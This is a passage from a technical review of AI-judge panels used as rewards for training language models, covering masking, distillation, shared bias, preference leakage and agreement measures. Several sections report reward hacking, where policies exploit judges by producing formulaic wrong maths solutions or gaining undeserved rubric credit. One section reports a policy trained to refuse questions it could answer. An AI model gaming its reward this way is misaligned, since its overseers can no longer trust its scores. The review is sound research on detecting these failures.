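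The weighting only mildly reduces the influence of uncertain judges. Even a judge that splits its probability evenly between 1 and 5 has a confidence of 0.2, a fifth of the maximum. A confident judge can also be wrong, in which case it pulls the reward towards the wrong rating.

### Results on medical and science questions

Liu and colleagues trained one set of policies on medical prompts and tested them on the English part of HealthBench, a benchmark that grades answers to health questions against rubrics. GPT-4o-mini was both the grader and one of the training judges, so its grades could favour policies that had learned to produce answers it scores highly. The researchers therefore had GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from another family, regrade many of the answers.

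| Source of reward | Graded by GPT-4o-mini | Graded by GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained policy | 0.257 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.296 | 0.285 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.338 | 0.332 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.339 | 0.308 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain average | 0.307 | – |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, average with mask | 0.347 | 0.322 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted | 0.330 | – |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted with mask | 0.364 | 0.355 |

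The plain average's result fell between those of its two members, as often happens when panels are used only for evaluation. With the mask added, it outperformed both. The weighted version needed a different pair of judges because Gemini's interface does not provide probabilities, and it outperformed its members only with the mask.

After regrading, the best panel still led DeepSeek alone by 2.3 points, which largely resolves the worry about overlap for that panel. The worry was reasonable, though, because the policy trained on GPT-4o-mini's scores lost 3.1 points under the new grader, and the masked Gemini-DeepSeek panel fell below DeepSeek alone.

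The best panel's judge calls cost $4.46 for a full training run of 6,400 outputs. Using the larger GPT-4o as the only judge cost $18.42 and produced a policy that scored 0.335.

The results on science questions are weaker. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions with fixed answers, the model trained on the best panel's scores got 41.2% and the model trained on the best single judge's scores got 40.6%, averaged over five training runs each. That difference is not statistically significant. When Liu and colleagues shuffled the answer options ten times, the panel-trained model averaged 39.3% and the best single-judge models 38.4%, which is also too small a difference to tell them apart.

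### How much the threshold matters

The threshold had a surprisingly large effect. The table shows HealthBench scores for the plain average of Gemini and DeepSeek on 1,000 prompts, and for the weighted DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini panel on half of the benchmark.

| Threshold τ | Outputs masked (Gemini, DeepSeek) | Score (Gemini, DeepSeek) | Score (DeepSeek, GPT-4o-mini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 0% | 0.314 | 0.331 |
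| 0.15 | 14% | 0.251 | – |
| 0.25 | 9% | 0.301 | 0.235 |
| 0.30 | 5% | 0.330 | 0.365 |
| 0.35 | 2% | 0.273 | 0.337 |

A threshold of 0.30 was best for both pairs, which is some evidence that it is a sensible choice. It also worked on the other half of the benchmark, where the second panel scored 0.362. But in the first pair, masking 5% of outputs raised the score by 1.6 points, while masking only 2% lowered it by 4.1. This is odd, because if removing disputed outputs helps, removing the most disputed 2% shouldn't do that much harm.

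Luck in individual training runs is a likely explanation. The confidence intervals for HealthBench account for the choice of test questions but not for variation between runs. Another experiment also suggests that luck played a part. Liu and colleagues replaced the confidence formula with the probability of each judge's most likely rating. In the worked example above, this would change the reward only from 0.74 to 0.75, but the policy's score on the 1,000 prompts dropped from 0.336 to 0.214, below the untrained policy's 0.266.

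It is therefore hard to tell how much the mask and the weighting each contribute. With a plain average of DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, the masked panel scored 0.295, well below either judge alone. When GPT-4o-mini alone supplied the reward and the second judge only helped decide which outputs to mask, the score was 0.342, barely above GPT-4o-mini without a mask. The full method beat every judge used alone on medical questions, but this result comes from one 4-billion-parameter policy and two judges. Repeated runs would be needed to show which parts of the method are responsible.

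### Longer answers

Training on a judge's scores also made the policy's answers much longer. On the 1,000-prompt test, which cut answers off at 1,024 tokens, the untrained policy wrote 1,610 characters on average. After training, the average was 3,016 with Gemini as the judge, 3,869 with GPT-4o-mini and 4,260 with DeepSeek. With gpt-oss-120b, 97% of answers had at least 4,000 characters. That policy scored 0.208 on this test but 0.322 on the full benchmark, which allowed much longer answers.

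Averaging is unlikely to fix this, because every one of these judges pushed the policy towards longer answers. With GPT-4o-mini as the only judge, a direct penalty on length brought the average answer length down to 1,815 characters and raised the score on this test from 0.296 to 0.314. A developer should probably try a length penalty before paying for a second judge.

### When the dissenting judge is right

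RaRE treats strong disagreement as a sign that the reward is unreliable. Liu and colleagues examined the judges' disagreements on 25,600 outputs from later runs that paired GPT-4o-mini with a newer DeepSeek model. The mask removed about a quarter of the outputs. GPT-4o-mini had given the higher rating in 99.6% of those cases, so most of the disagreement came from it being more lenient than the DeepSeek model.

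If one judge is consistently more lenient than another, GRPO cancels the difference out of the reward, but the difference still distorts the mask. A threshold of 0.30 corresponds to a gap of 1.2 rating points. If one judge usually rates outputs 0.8 points higher than another, RaRE masks an output when that gap widens by another 0.4 points or shifts by 2 points in the other direction. Subtracting each judge's average rating before measuring disagreement would probably help, but Liu and colleagues did not test this.

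The stricter judge was sometimes plainly correct. One question was whether doctors may override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow to her mother. The rubric required the answer to say that they should not, but the policy's output argued that they could. GPT-4o-mini rated it 4.99 and DeepSeek rated it 1.96. The mask would discard this output, so the policy would not learn from DeepSeek's low score.

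The same thing could happen to a safety warning that only one judge gives. Suppose one judge notices a dangerous dose and rates the output 1, while the other rates it 5. A plain average gives a reward of 0.6. If the rest of the group averages 0.8, GRPO makes the dangerous output less likely. The mask sets the output's advantage to zero, which removes even this partial correction. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the risk and recommend auditing such policies separately. For safety criteria, a developer could instead use the lowest rating, as in a minority veto, or send the output to a person.

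A mask also doesn't help with problems that all the judges miss. In a detailed comparison, every trained policy, including those trained with panels, did worse than the untrained one on HealthBench conversations that described a real emergency.

A developer can also keep the panel out of training and use it to check a separate training judge. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one judge supplies the reward while GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 assess the same outputs against the same rubrics, and only their unanimous judgments count. If the training judge's scores rise faster than the panel's, the policy may be exploiting that judge. A panel that supplies the reward can't provide this independent check, and using an ensemble for the reward has not reliably stopped policies from exploiting it.

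### Distilling a panel into one judge

Distillation trains a smaller model on a panel's outputs, so most of the panel's computation is done only once. In *JudgePanel*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this at Amazon with 20,000 human-labelled comparisons from Chatbot Arena.

Several large models first judged each pair separately. If they disagreed, they discussed the pair and could revise their verdicts. If they still disagreed, a final judge read the discussion and decided. The researchers kept about 8,500 written discussions whose verdict matched the human label. They trained Qwen3-14B to write such discussions, playing all the judges in turn, and then improved it with reinforcement learning. The rewards depended on the correctness of the verdict, the quality of the discussion, whether discussing had helped, and the format.

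The table compares this with simpler training data for the same model on RewardBench and RM-Bench. RM-Bench tests whether a judge detects small differences in content.

| Training of Qwen3-14B | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2% | 72.3% |
| Human labels only | 87.8% | 76.3% |
| One model's reasoning | 88.1% | 77.6% |
| Separate verdicts and a majority vote | 88.5% | 78.6% |
| Panel discussions | 89.5% | 83.8% |
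| Panel discussions, then reinforcement learning | 91.3% | 87.5% |

Discussions were better training data than votes, especially on RM-Bench, even though debate made judges less accurate or less consistent in some tests. Filtering may explain this, since it used human labels to remove every discussion that had led the panel to a wrong verdict.

The full panel remained more accurate on RewardBench, at 94.5%. Although the distilled judge has 14 billion parameters compared with the panel's 260 billion, it only reduced the time to judge 100 pairs from 2.9 minutes to 1.5, because it still writes out the whole discussion.

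The filter removed every pair on which the panel disagreed with people, so the distilled judge never learned from the human labels that could have corrected the panel. If the panel judged all 20,000 pairs, it agreed with people on fewer than half, though ties make these labels hard to match.

The filter also checks only the verdict, not the argument. In one published discussion, the judges compare two programs, and the second is better because it includes a necessary check that the first lacks. One judge calls that check redundant. It prefers the second program mainly because the first supposedly mishandles negative numbers, but the first program excludes negative numbers. Another judge accepts this argument and changes its verdict, so the panel reaches the right answer partly for a wrong reason. A model trained on such discussions can learn to repeat faulty arguments in cases where they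 lead to the wrong verdict.

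## How AI feedback departs from human preferences

A policy trained on AI feedback learns to produce what its judges reward, which may differ from what people prefer. The difference can come from a constant bias in the judges, from training that pushes the policy towards the judges' mistakes, or from later changes in the judges, the outputs or people's standards.

Suppose a judge agrees with people except for a constant bias, present before training starts, that adds one point to every long answer. If 20% of the policy's answers are long, the judge overrates the policy by 0.2 points on average. Because training rewards length, the share of long answers might rise to 90%, and the unchanged judge would then overrate the policy by 0.9 points, an increase called drift through training. Drift over time occurs if a new version of the judge adds two points for length, or if users grow tired of long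 answers.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) checks for drift during training by scoring the policy's answers with both the training judge and a stronger judge every 20 steps and comparing the two sets of scores for divergence. The paper argues that a fixed bias in either judge can't create or remove such a divergence. That is true if the bias adds the same amount to every output, but a bonus for length does create a divergence because the policy can earn it more often.

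### Constant bias and related models

Even a moderate constant bias can have a large effect on a policy. Qian (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"*, used GLM-5.3-Flash to compare short Chinese essays written by a 0.6-billion-parameter model. Qian showed the judge each pair in both orders and kept only the pairs where it chose the same essay both times. The judge chose the shorter essay in 68% of these pairs. After the model was trained with DPO on 240 of them, its median essay length fell from 237 characters to 75, although the prompt asked for about 300.

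Training on pairs of nearly equal length also shortened the essays, probably because the judge favoured a colloquial style that tends to be brief. Adding a loss term that rewards the policy for giving the chosen essays a high probability brought the median length back up to 156 characters. Qian tested only one small model and one kind of essay, but the same thing could happen with any preference that the labels repeat often enough.

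A judge may also favour a policy because the two are related. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, and fine-tuned a separate copy of Mistral-7B on each set of answers. The large models then judged the copies against one another. Suppose GPT-4o gives the copy trained on its own answers 60% of the wins, and Gemini gives that same copy 40%. The two judges' average is 50%, so GPT-4o's figure is 20% above it. The leakage score for this pair of judges is the average of that excess and the equivalent figure for Gemini and the copy trained on Gemini's answers.

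The score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini but about zero for GPT-4o and Llama, so the effect depends on the models. When other models from the GPT and Gemini families judged, the score fell to 8.9% for close relatives and 2.8% for older ones. It was only 5.2% when Li and colleagues used DPO on the judges' verdicts instead of fine-tuning on the judges' answers. AI feedback therefore seems to pass on less of a judge's preferences than fine-tuning on its answers does, but many developers use both.

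The judges recognised answers from the copies trained on their own text no better than chance, but a small classifier identified the source of 82.4% of answers. Rewriting the answers to remove their style roughly halved the score for GPT-4o and Gemini, from 17.5% to 9.0% in a later run with a newer Gemini judge.

The leakage score compares judges only with each other. Li and colleagues also used human-labelled comparisons in which one answer came from a model trained on GPT-4's text. GPT-4's error rate as a judge was 17.8 percentage points higher when people preferred the other answer than when they preferred that model's answer. Changing the prompt to counter the bias didn't help, but correcting the judge's scores with held-out examples reduced the difference to 7.3 points. A developer without such examples should at least evaluate a policy with judges from model families other than those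 that supplied its training data.

### The part of the error that averaging leaves

Whether a panel narrows these gaps depends on which errors its members share. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, treat judge j's score for an output a as a sum:

score = q(a) + b_j + c(a) + u_j(a)

Here q is the output's true quality, b_j is judge j's leniency on that prompt, c is the error all judges share, and u_j is the error specific to judge j. Both errors vary from output to output, but b_j is the same for every output to a given prompt, so it doesn't affect which output wins.

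Averaging J judges leaves the shared error untouched and divides the variance of the separate errors by J:

variance of the panel's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

The judges' disagreement, measured as the variance of their scores around the panel's mean, depends only on the separate errors. If the judges are equally lenient, its expected value is

expected disagreement = Var(u) · (J − 1)/J.

If every judge's total error has variance σ², and any two judges' errors have correlation ρ, then Var(c) = ρσ² and Var(u) = (1 − ρ)σ². The variance of the panel's error becomes

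v = σ²(1/J + (J − 1)ρ/J),

which is σ² divided by the effective number of votes.

A panel that agrees more can therefore be less reliable. For five judges with σ = 1, raising ρ from 0.1 to 0.8 lowers the expected disagreement from 0.72 to 0.16 but triples the variance of the panel's error, from 0.28 to 0.84. Methods that act on disagreement, such as RaRE's mask, respond to the judges' separate errors but not to the error they share.

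No analysis of the scores alone can find the error that the judges share. Suppose every judge gives long answers one point more than short ones. The scores would be the same whether long answers were one point better or were no better and every judge had the same bias toward length. Afrin and Shihab prove that, in general, adding any amount to an output's quality and subtracting it from the shared error leaves every judge's score unchanged. Separating quality from shared error takes outside evidence, such as human labels or answers that a program can check, or an assumption like CARE's that quality is the strongest factor the scores have in common.

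Outside evidence also contains errors. If a developer subtracts one noisy measure of quality from all the judges' scores, the measure's noise looks exactly like an error that all the judges share. Two measures with independent errors would solve this, because their noise cancels when the developer calculates the covariance between the two sets of estimated errors. But such measures are hard to find. Two models that Afrin and Shihab tried as measures had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so at least one of them measured quality poorly on the open-ended prompts.

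### How selection magnifies error

Best-of-K selection favours outputs whose scores are too high. A panel whose errors average zero across all outputs will still, on average, overrate the output it selects. This overstatement can't exceed the largest error among the K candidates. If large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with variance v, the expected overstatement, apart from leniency, is at most

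√(2v log K),

where log is the natural logarithm. The table applies this to K = 16 and σ = 1. The last column gives the expected overstatement when errors and true quality both follow normal distributions and quality also has a variance of 1.

| Panel | v | Upper bound | Expected overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 1.00 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Five independent judges | 0.20 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| Five judges, correlation 0.4 | 0.52 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
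| Unlimited judges, correlation 0.4 | 0.40 | 1.5 | 0.6 |

These are upper bounds, so the actual overstatement can be much smaller. But a larger search can cancel a panel's advantage. With K = 256, the bound for five correlated judges is 2.4, the same as for one judge with K = 16. The selected output may also be worse than the best candidate, on average by at most twice the bound.

Afrin and Shihab also tested every panel that could be formed from five judges on mathematics problems, using 32 solutions to each problem from a small model. On the 120 test problems, the full panel selected a correct solution 10% of the time, compared with about 7% for a single judge on average, and it overrated its selections less. About 37% of the problems had a correct solution among the candidates, and the full panel failed to select one for most of these. None of the weighted or more cautious rules for combining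 the judges' scores selected measurably better solutions than a plain mean.

The theory covers selection from a fixed set of candidates and searches in which the judges' errors stay as small as before. It doesn't cover a policy that changes throughout training, because the judges may make larger errors on its new outputs. Evidence about training has to come from experiments.

### Ensembles of reward models

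Early experiments on this problem used several reward models instead of prompted judges. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. A much larger reward model stood in for people, supplying the training labels and scoring the final outputs. In some experiments, Coste and colleagues reversed 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement.

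They compared the plain mean of the five scores with two cautious rules. One rule used the lowest score, and the other subtracted a multiple of the scores' variance from their mean. For scores of 6, 6, 6, 6 and 1, the mean is 5 and the variance is 4, so subtracting half the variance gives a reward of 3.

With best-of-K selection from up to 12,500 outputs, neither cautious rule showed over-optimisation, in which the policy's reward keeps rising while its true quality falls. The plain mean did when the labels were noisy. With PPO, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation without eliminating it, but adding a small penalty for moving away from the original policy stopped it. A single reward model needed a penalty twenty times as large, which also lowered the quality of the final policy.

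This setup favoured ensembles. Because the large reward model defined true quality, any mistake it made about human preferences counted as correct, and all five smaller models could learn that mistake without penalty.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) studied reward models using human preference data for dialogue and summaries. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, then trained five reward models from each language model. The reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they disagreed about a policy's outputs once the policy had been trained against one of them. Even before that training, two reward models with different pretraining picked different outputs as the best of 16 more than half the time.

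Ensembles of reward models did better than single reward models, and ensembles whose members had different pretraining did better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning. But policies trained on the ensembles still exploited errors that all the members shared. Summaries became too short when the reward was for factual accuracy and too long when it was for general quality, and the dialogue assistant overused formulaic answers.

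*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains this result mathematically. As an ensemble grows, the policy it produces approaches the one that is best under the members' average reward. That average matches true quality if the members have no common bias. If they share a bias, adding members brings the policy closer to what the biased average rewards.

### A panel whose reward rose while accuracy fell

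Prompted judges showed the same weakness in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026), which trained a policy, Qwen3-4B-Base, to solve grade-school mathematics problems. A judge received each solution with the question "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes". At first the policy judged its own solutions, and its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost matching a policy trained with the correct answers.

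Rentschler and Roberts continued training well beyond this point. Reward kept rising while accuracy collapsed. The solutions became formulaic and had little to do with the problems, but the judge still approved them.

Next, they averaged the log-probabilities from four judges: the policy itself and fixed models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy again fell late in training because the policy had found kinds of wrong solution that most of the panel accepted. Adding three judges from other developers did not prevent the collapse, though a stronger panel might have delayed it, since all four judges were fairly small and one was the policy itself.

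Giving the judge a few known answers worked much better. When Rentschler and Roberts had a policy judge itself and put the correct answer in the judge's prompt for 1% of problems, accuracy declined only slightly late in training. With correct answers for 10% of problems, accuracy stayed stable. This fits Afrin and Shihab's theory, in which outside evidence can expose an error that additional judges would share.

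### How twelve verdicts removed a category

The collapse in mathematics was easy to see because accuracy fell. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, found damage that the usual measures do not detect. Across 814 runs, they trained two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". The reward was 1 if the judge accepted the answer, 0 if the judge rejected it and 0.5 for "I don't know". Answering therefore had a higher expected reward than "I don't know" only if the judge was more likely than not to accept the answer.

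The judges were open models of similar size to the policies and had no access to the correct answers. Each judge estimated the probability that an answer was correct and accepted the answer if that probability exceeded a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a Qwen3.5-9B judge accepted so many wrong answers that the policies learned to answer everything. Yue and Vance therefore raised the threshold until the judge accepted 35% of the untrained policy's answers. For Llama, the resulting threshold was about 0.98, so the judge rejected the correct answer "Rome" for the capital of the Roman Republic, which it had given a probability of 0.96.

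Seventeen of the 750 training questions were about the capitals of former states. Llama had answered 12 of them correctly before training, and the judge rejected 11 of those answers. Yue and Vance then tested Llama on other former states, such as Yugoslavia and Austria-Hungary. It had known 187 of these capitals before training, but now said "I don't know" when asked about 98% of them. It still answered almost all questions about present-day capitals. When the researchers prevented it from saying "I don't know", it correctly named 94% of the capitals it had declined to give, so it had not forgotten them.

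To check that the twelve verdicts caused this, Yue and Vance replaced the judge with a fixed list of rejections copied from a Mistral judge. They changed only the list's verdicts on the twelve answers.

| Rejected answers, out of twelve | Known capitals refused by Llama | Known capitals refused by Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

Each figure is the average of only two runs, but each policy refused more capitals in every run with all twelve answers rejected than in any run with none rejected. The effect doesn't require a very strict judge. In a similar test with a judge that accepted as many answers as the answer key did, Llama refused 5% of the capitals when the list accepted the twelve answers and 90% when it rejected them.

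The policies also exaggerated their judges' tendency to reject answers to some kinds of question more than others. An OLMo judge would have rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day ones. After training with that judge, Llama came close to following a rule about which questions to answer, refusing 89% of those about former states and 5% of those about present-day ones.

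### Why the usual measures hid the loss

Any strict judge makes a policy refuse some questions that it could answer. Yue and Vance compared their judges with an answer key combined with random rejections, at a rate set so that both groups of policies said "I don't know" equally often. Per hundred new questions, policies trained with the judges refused 25.5 that they could answer, and those trained with random rejections refused 26.6. The totals were almost the same, but training with the judges concentrated the refusals in certain categories.

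Suppose a policy could correctly answer 1,000 test questions, 100 of them about former states. It could refuse 250 questions by refusing a quarter of every category, or by refusing all 100 questions about former states and 150 of the others. Its accuracy and its rate of "I don't know" would be the same in both cases, and only a breakdown by category would show the difference.

Yue and Vance also tried a panel of five judges that accepted an answer if at least three members did. It was better than its members at telling right answers from wrong ones. But at the strict setting, it still rejected ten or eleven of the twelve training answers, and the trained policies refused 85% (Qwen) and 95% (Llama) of the former-state capitals they had known. The judges mostly rejected the same correct answers. When one of the four main judges rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three did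 too 76% to 88% of the time.

The strict threshold was part of the cause. A looser version of the panel would have rejected only two of the twelve answers for one policy and four for the other, but Yue and Vance did not train with it. A much stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, caused no loss of known capitals at its ordinary threshold.

Isolated mistakes did much less harm. When a judge rewarded a wrong answer, the policy often kept that answer for the same question, but only about 9% of the effect carried over to new questions. Mistakes spread to new questions when they followed a pattern the policy could recognise, such as the type of question or the length of the answer. Developers can look for such patterns before training by checking which types of correct answers the judge rejects most often.

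These experiments covered short factual questions and fairly small policies. One attempt used a different task, about refusing requests, and the judges' rejections did not concentrate in particular categories, so it is unclear how often they do in open-ended conversation.

### Using a separate panel to detect drift

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate gpt-oss-120b as the training judge. A separate panel checked the training judge. According to the panel's majority, before training GPT-4o-mini wrongly marked 10.3% of medical criteria and 19.8% of science criteria as met, compared with 4.8% and 5.5% for gpt-oss-120b.

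Every 25 steps, the researchers calculated what share of the criteria that the policy had newly satisfied, according to its training judge, were rejected by all three panel members. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. By the end, most of the policy's apparent new gains were mistakes by the judge. With gpt-oss-120b, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

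The difference also appeared on medical questions in HealthBench, whose rubrics came from physicians. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini reached its best score at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The policy trained with gpt-oss-120b was still improving at the end. GPT-4o-mini's own scores kept rising during training, so developers relying on them would not have known to stop.

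Mahmoud and colleagues also found a signal that doesn't require a panel. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then compared the probabilities it assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. The two probabilities moved closer together as the policy learned to meet the rubric without being shown it. This measure closely followed the panel's scores in all four main runs and peaked within 100 steps of them.

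A more accurate judge did not close the whole gap, because the rubrics were incomplete. On medical questions, the panel compared the untrained model with the policy trained with gpt-oss-120b. The three judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. Without the rubrics, they rated the trained policy's answers as more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9% was for checking that claims were true or that unwanted content was absent. A panel applying the same rubrics would have rewarded the same behaviour.

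No people took part in that comparison, so the judges' own preferences may explain some of the result. The two training judges made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions, although GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many. The panel may also make some of these mistakes, in which case the true share of undeserved credit is higher than the reported figures.

### Changes in judges and in human standards

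A judge can change even when the policy does not, usually because its developer releases a new version. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) measured this with language models that review scientific papers. The share of papers accepted fell by 52 percentage points between an earlier and a later version of Claude Opus, and by 53 points between two versions of Gemini. Running the same version again changed the verdict on at most five papers, so random variation can't explain these drops.

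GRPO would cancel out a uniform change in a judge's strictness, but the change disrupts any method with a fixed threshold, such as a filter that keeps only responses scoring above 6. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) found that new versions of a judge can also rank outputs differently. When they do, no single conversion from new scores to old ones can restore the earlier verdicts, so the developer has to score the outputs again.

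A newer version of a judge doesn't necessarily agree more with people. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined five version changes in essay scoring. All five changed the judge's strictness, and four clearly changed its agreement with human scores. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 raised agreement by 0.03 to 0.06 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but the move from 4.5 to 4.6 lowered it by 0.09 to 0.13. Developers who switch judges between training runs may therefore unintentionally change what the policy learns. Keeping one fixed version avoids this, which is easier with open-weight judges than with those another company hosts.

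Even if a judge stays the same, its agreement with people can drift as the outputs it rates or people's standards change. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a judge that checked automatically written explanations of recommendations. Each week, at least three people rated a new sample, and the judge passed if its score was no more than two standard deviations below the average rater's. It passed every week of a large online test, even on newly added titles, so the study found no measurable drift in agreement.

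But the people reading the samples kept finding kinds of bad explanation that the agreement scores didn't reveal and the guidelines didn't cover. The developers had to revise the guidelines, which changed the standard for both the human raters and the judge. A judge that still followed the old guidelines would have applied an outdated standard. This is weaker evidence than the tests of new judge versions, because it shows people refining written rules rather than changing their preferences.

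Old human labels are useful for detecting a change in the judge. *Who Drifted* (2026) points out that if the judge's scores on a fixed set of labelled items change, the judge must have changed, not the system it evaluates. The same labels can't reveal a change in human standards, because they record what people thought at the time of labelling. Detecting that change requires new human labels.

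## Measuring how well AI judges agree with people

To check a judge against people, a developer needs a sample of items that both have labelled and a measure of how well the labels match. Every common measure misses some kind of error, so the right measure depends on how the developer will use the judge's verdicts.

### Agreement, chance and rank

The simplest measure is the share of items on which the judge and a person give the same verdict. This share can be high just because one verdict is much more common. Suppose a judge and a person each accept 90 of 100 answers. They both accept 85 and both reject 5, so they agree on 90%, but the judge rejects only half of the ten answers that the person rejects.

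Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two raters each accept 90% of answers, by chance they would both accept 81% and both reject 1%, so chance agreement is 0.82. If they actually agree on 90% of answers, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. If each rater had accepted half of the answers, the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.80.

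The 2024 study *Judging the Judges* used Scott's pi, a measure similar to kappa, to check how well judges agreed with people when marking trivia answers. Llama-3 8B agreed with people on more than 80% of answers, but its pi was only 0.59. Raw agreement also doesn't show the direction of a judge's errors. A judge that agrees with people on 85% of answers can misstate a model's accuracy by 15 points if all its errors go in the same direction. Some judges with high agreement in the study were off by 10 to 20 points.

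In its basic form, kappa compares two raters and treats all disagreements as equally bad. Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters, tolerates missing ratings, and can count a disagreement between 1 and 5 as worse than one between 4 and 5:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance.

Kappa and alpha both depend on the mix of items being scored. If nearly all the items deserve the same score, chance alone would produce very little disagreement, so a few mistakes can bring alpha down to zero or below. An alpha of 0.5 on one dataset may therefore reflect better judging than an alpha of 0.6 on another.

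Rank correlations, such as Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau, measure whether the judge and people put items in the same order. They ignore constant leniency, so a judge that scores every answer one point higher than people do correlates perfectly with them but never gives the same score. That leniency matters for a filter with a fixed threshold but not for GRPO. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed 13 studies and found correlations between judges and experts from 0.40 to 0.94, with a median of 0.69. These correlations don't measure how often the judges and experts gave the same score.

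A correlation also depends on what the judge ranks. In the trivia study, Mistral 7B had a pi of 0.66 on single answers, but its ranking of nine models correlated at 0.98 with the human ranking. Its mistakes were similar for every model, so they mostly cancelled out when it compared models. A judge like this could rank models for a leaderboard, but it would produce poor preference labels.

### Why a judge needs a human baseline

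These numbers are hard to interpret until the developer knows how well people agree with each other on the same items. A kappa of 0.6 between a judge and a person would be excellent if two people reached 0.5 and poor if they reached 0.95.

In *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026), users compared two AI agents' analyses of the users' own data. GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and MiMo V2.6 Pro then judged 500 of the pairs, and each matched the user's vote on 66% to 67% of them. People agreed with each other at similar rates in some early preference-training projects, so these judges might match a user's vote about as often as another user would. But only one user voted on each pair, so nobody knows how often a second user would have agreed.

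Some of the disagreement was clearly systematic. Users chose the report with more figures 69.7% of the time, compared with an average of 56.7% for the judges. In 37 pairs, the judges agreed that one report had better figures and the other was more correct. Each judge chose the more correct report in 68% to 78% of these pairs, while users chose it in 40.5%. This comparison favours the judges because they decided which report was more correct. Still, users may well miss statistical errors that a judge notices, in which case agreement with users would be a poor measure of accuracy.

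### The alternative annotator test

Even with a human baseline, a developer needs a rule for deciding when a judge is good enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose one that needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items. It works as follows:

1. Leave out one annotator. For each item, measure how closely the judge's label matches the remaining annotators' labels, and how closely the left-out annotator's label does.
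2. Calculate the judge's advantage probability, which is the share of items on which the judge matches the others at least as well as the left-out annotator does. Calculate the annotator's advantage probability the same way. Ties count for both.
3. Test whether the judge's probability is significantly higher than the annotator's minus an allowance, ε, for the judge's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues use an ε of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers.
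4. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests.
5. Accept the judge if it beats at least half of the annotators.

Suppose that on 100 items the judge is closer to the other annotators on 18, the left-out annotator is closer on 22, and they tie on 60. Ties count for both, so the judge's advantage probability is 0.78 and the annotator's is 0.82. The difference of 0.04 has a standard error of about 0.063. With ε = 0.2, the difference is 2.5 standard errors below ε, so the judge beats this annotator. With ε = 0.1, it is only about one standard error below, so the judge does not beat the annotator. The judge can pass the test while being slightly worse than the people it replaces, and how much worse depends on ε.

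Calderon and colleagues tried six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with some kind of prompt. No model passed on MT-Bench, where experts compared two conversations, the task most like AI feedback. On SummEval, a set of rated summaries, no model passed until its prompt included four examples with human labels. Majority votes over several models and prompts did no better than a single model with such examples. These models are now old, but adding a few labelled examples is still an easy thing to try before adding judges.

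The test is harder to pass when annotators disagree a lot, because the other annotators' labels are then a noisy target. A failure may therefore result from unclear guidelines rather than a bad judge.

*STATe-of-Thoughts* (Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues, 2026) used part of the test on a very subjective task. In the study, 288 people judged which of two arguments for banning single-use plastics was more persuasive, with 50 pairs in total. GPT-5-mini had an advantage probability of 0.841 and agreed with the human majority on 72% of pairs. Two people agreed only 56% of the time, and alpha for the human judgments was 0.118.

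GPT-5-mini's advantage probability of 0.841 is inflated because ties count in the judge's favour. If people split about 67 to 33 on every pair, two of them would agree 56% of the time. A judge that chose at random would then have an advantage probability of about 0.66, and a randomly chosen person would have about 0.78. GPT-5-mini probably agreed with the majority more often than a typical participant did, but by a modest margin.

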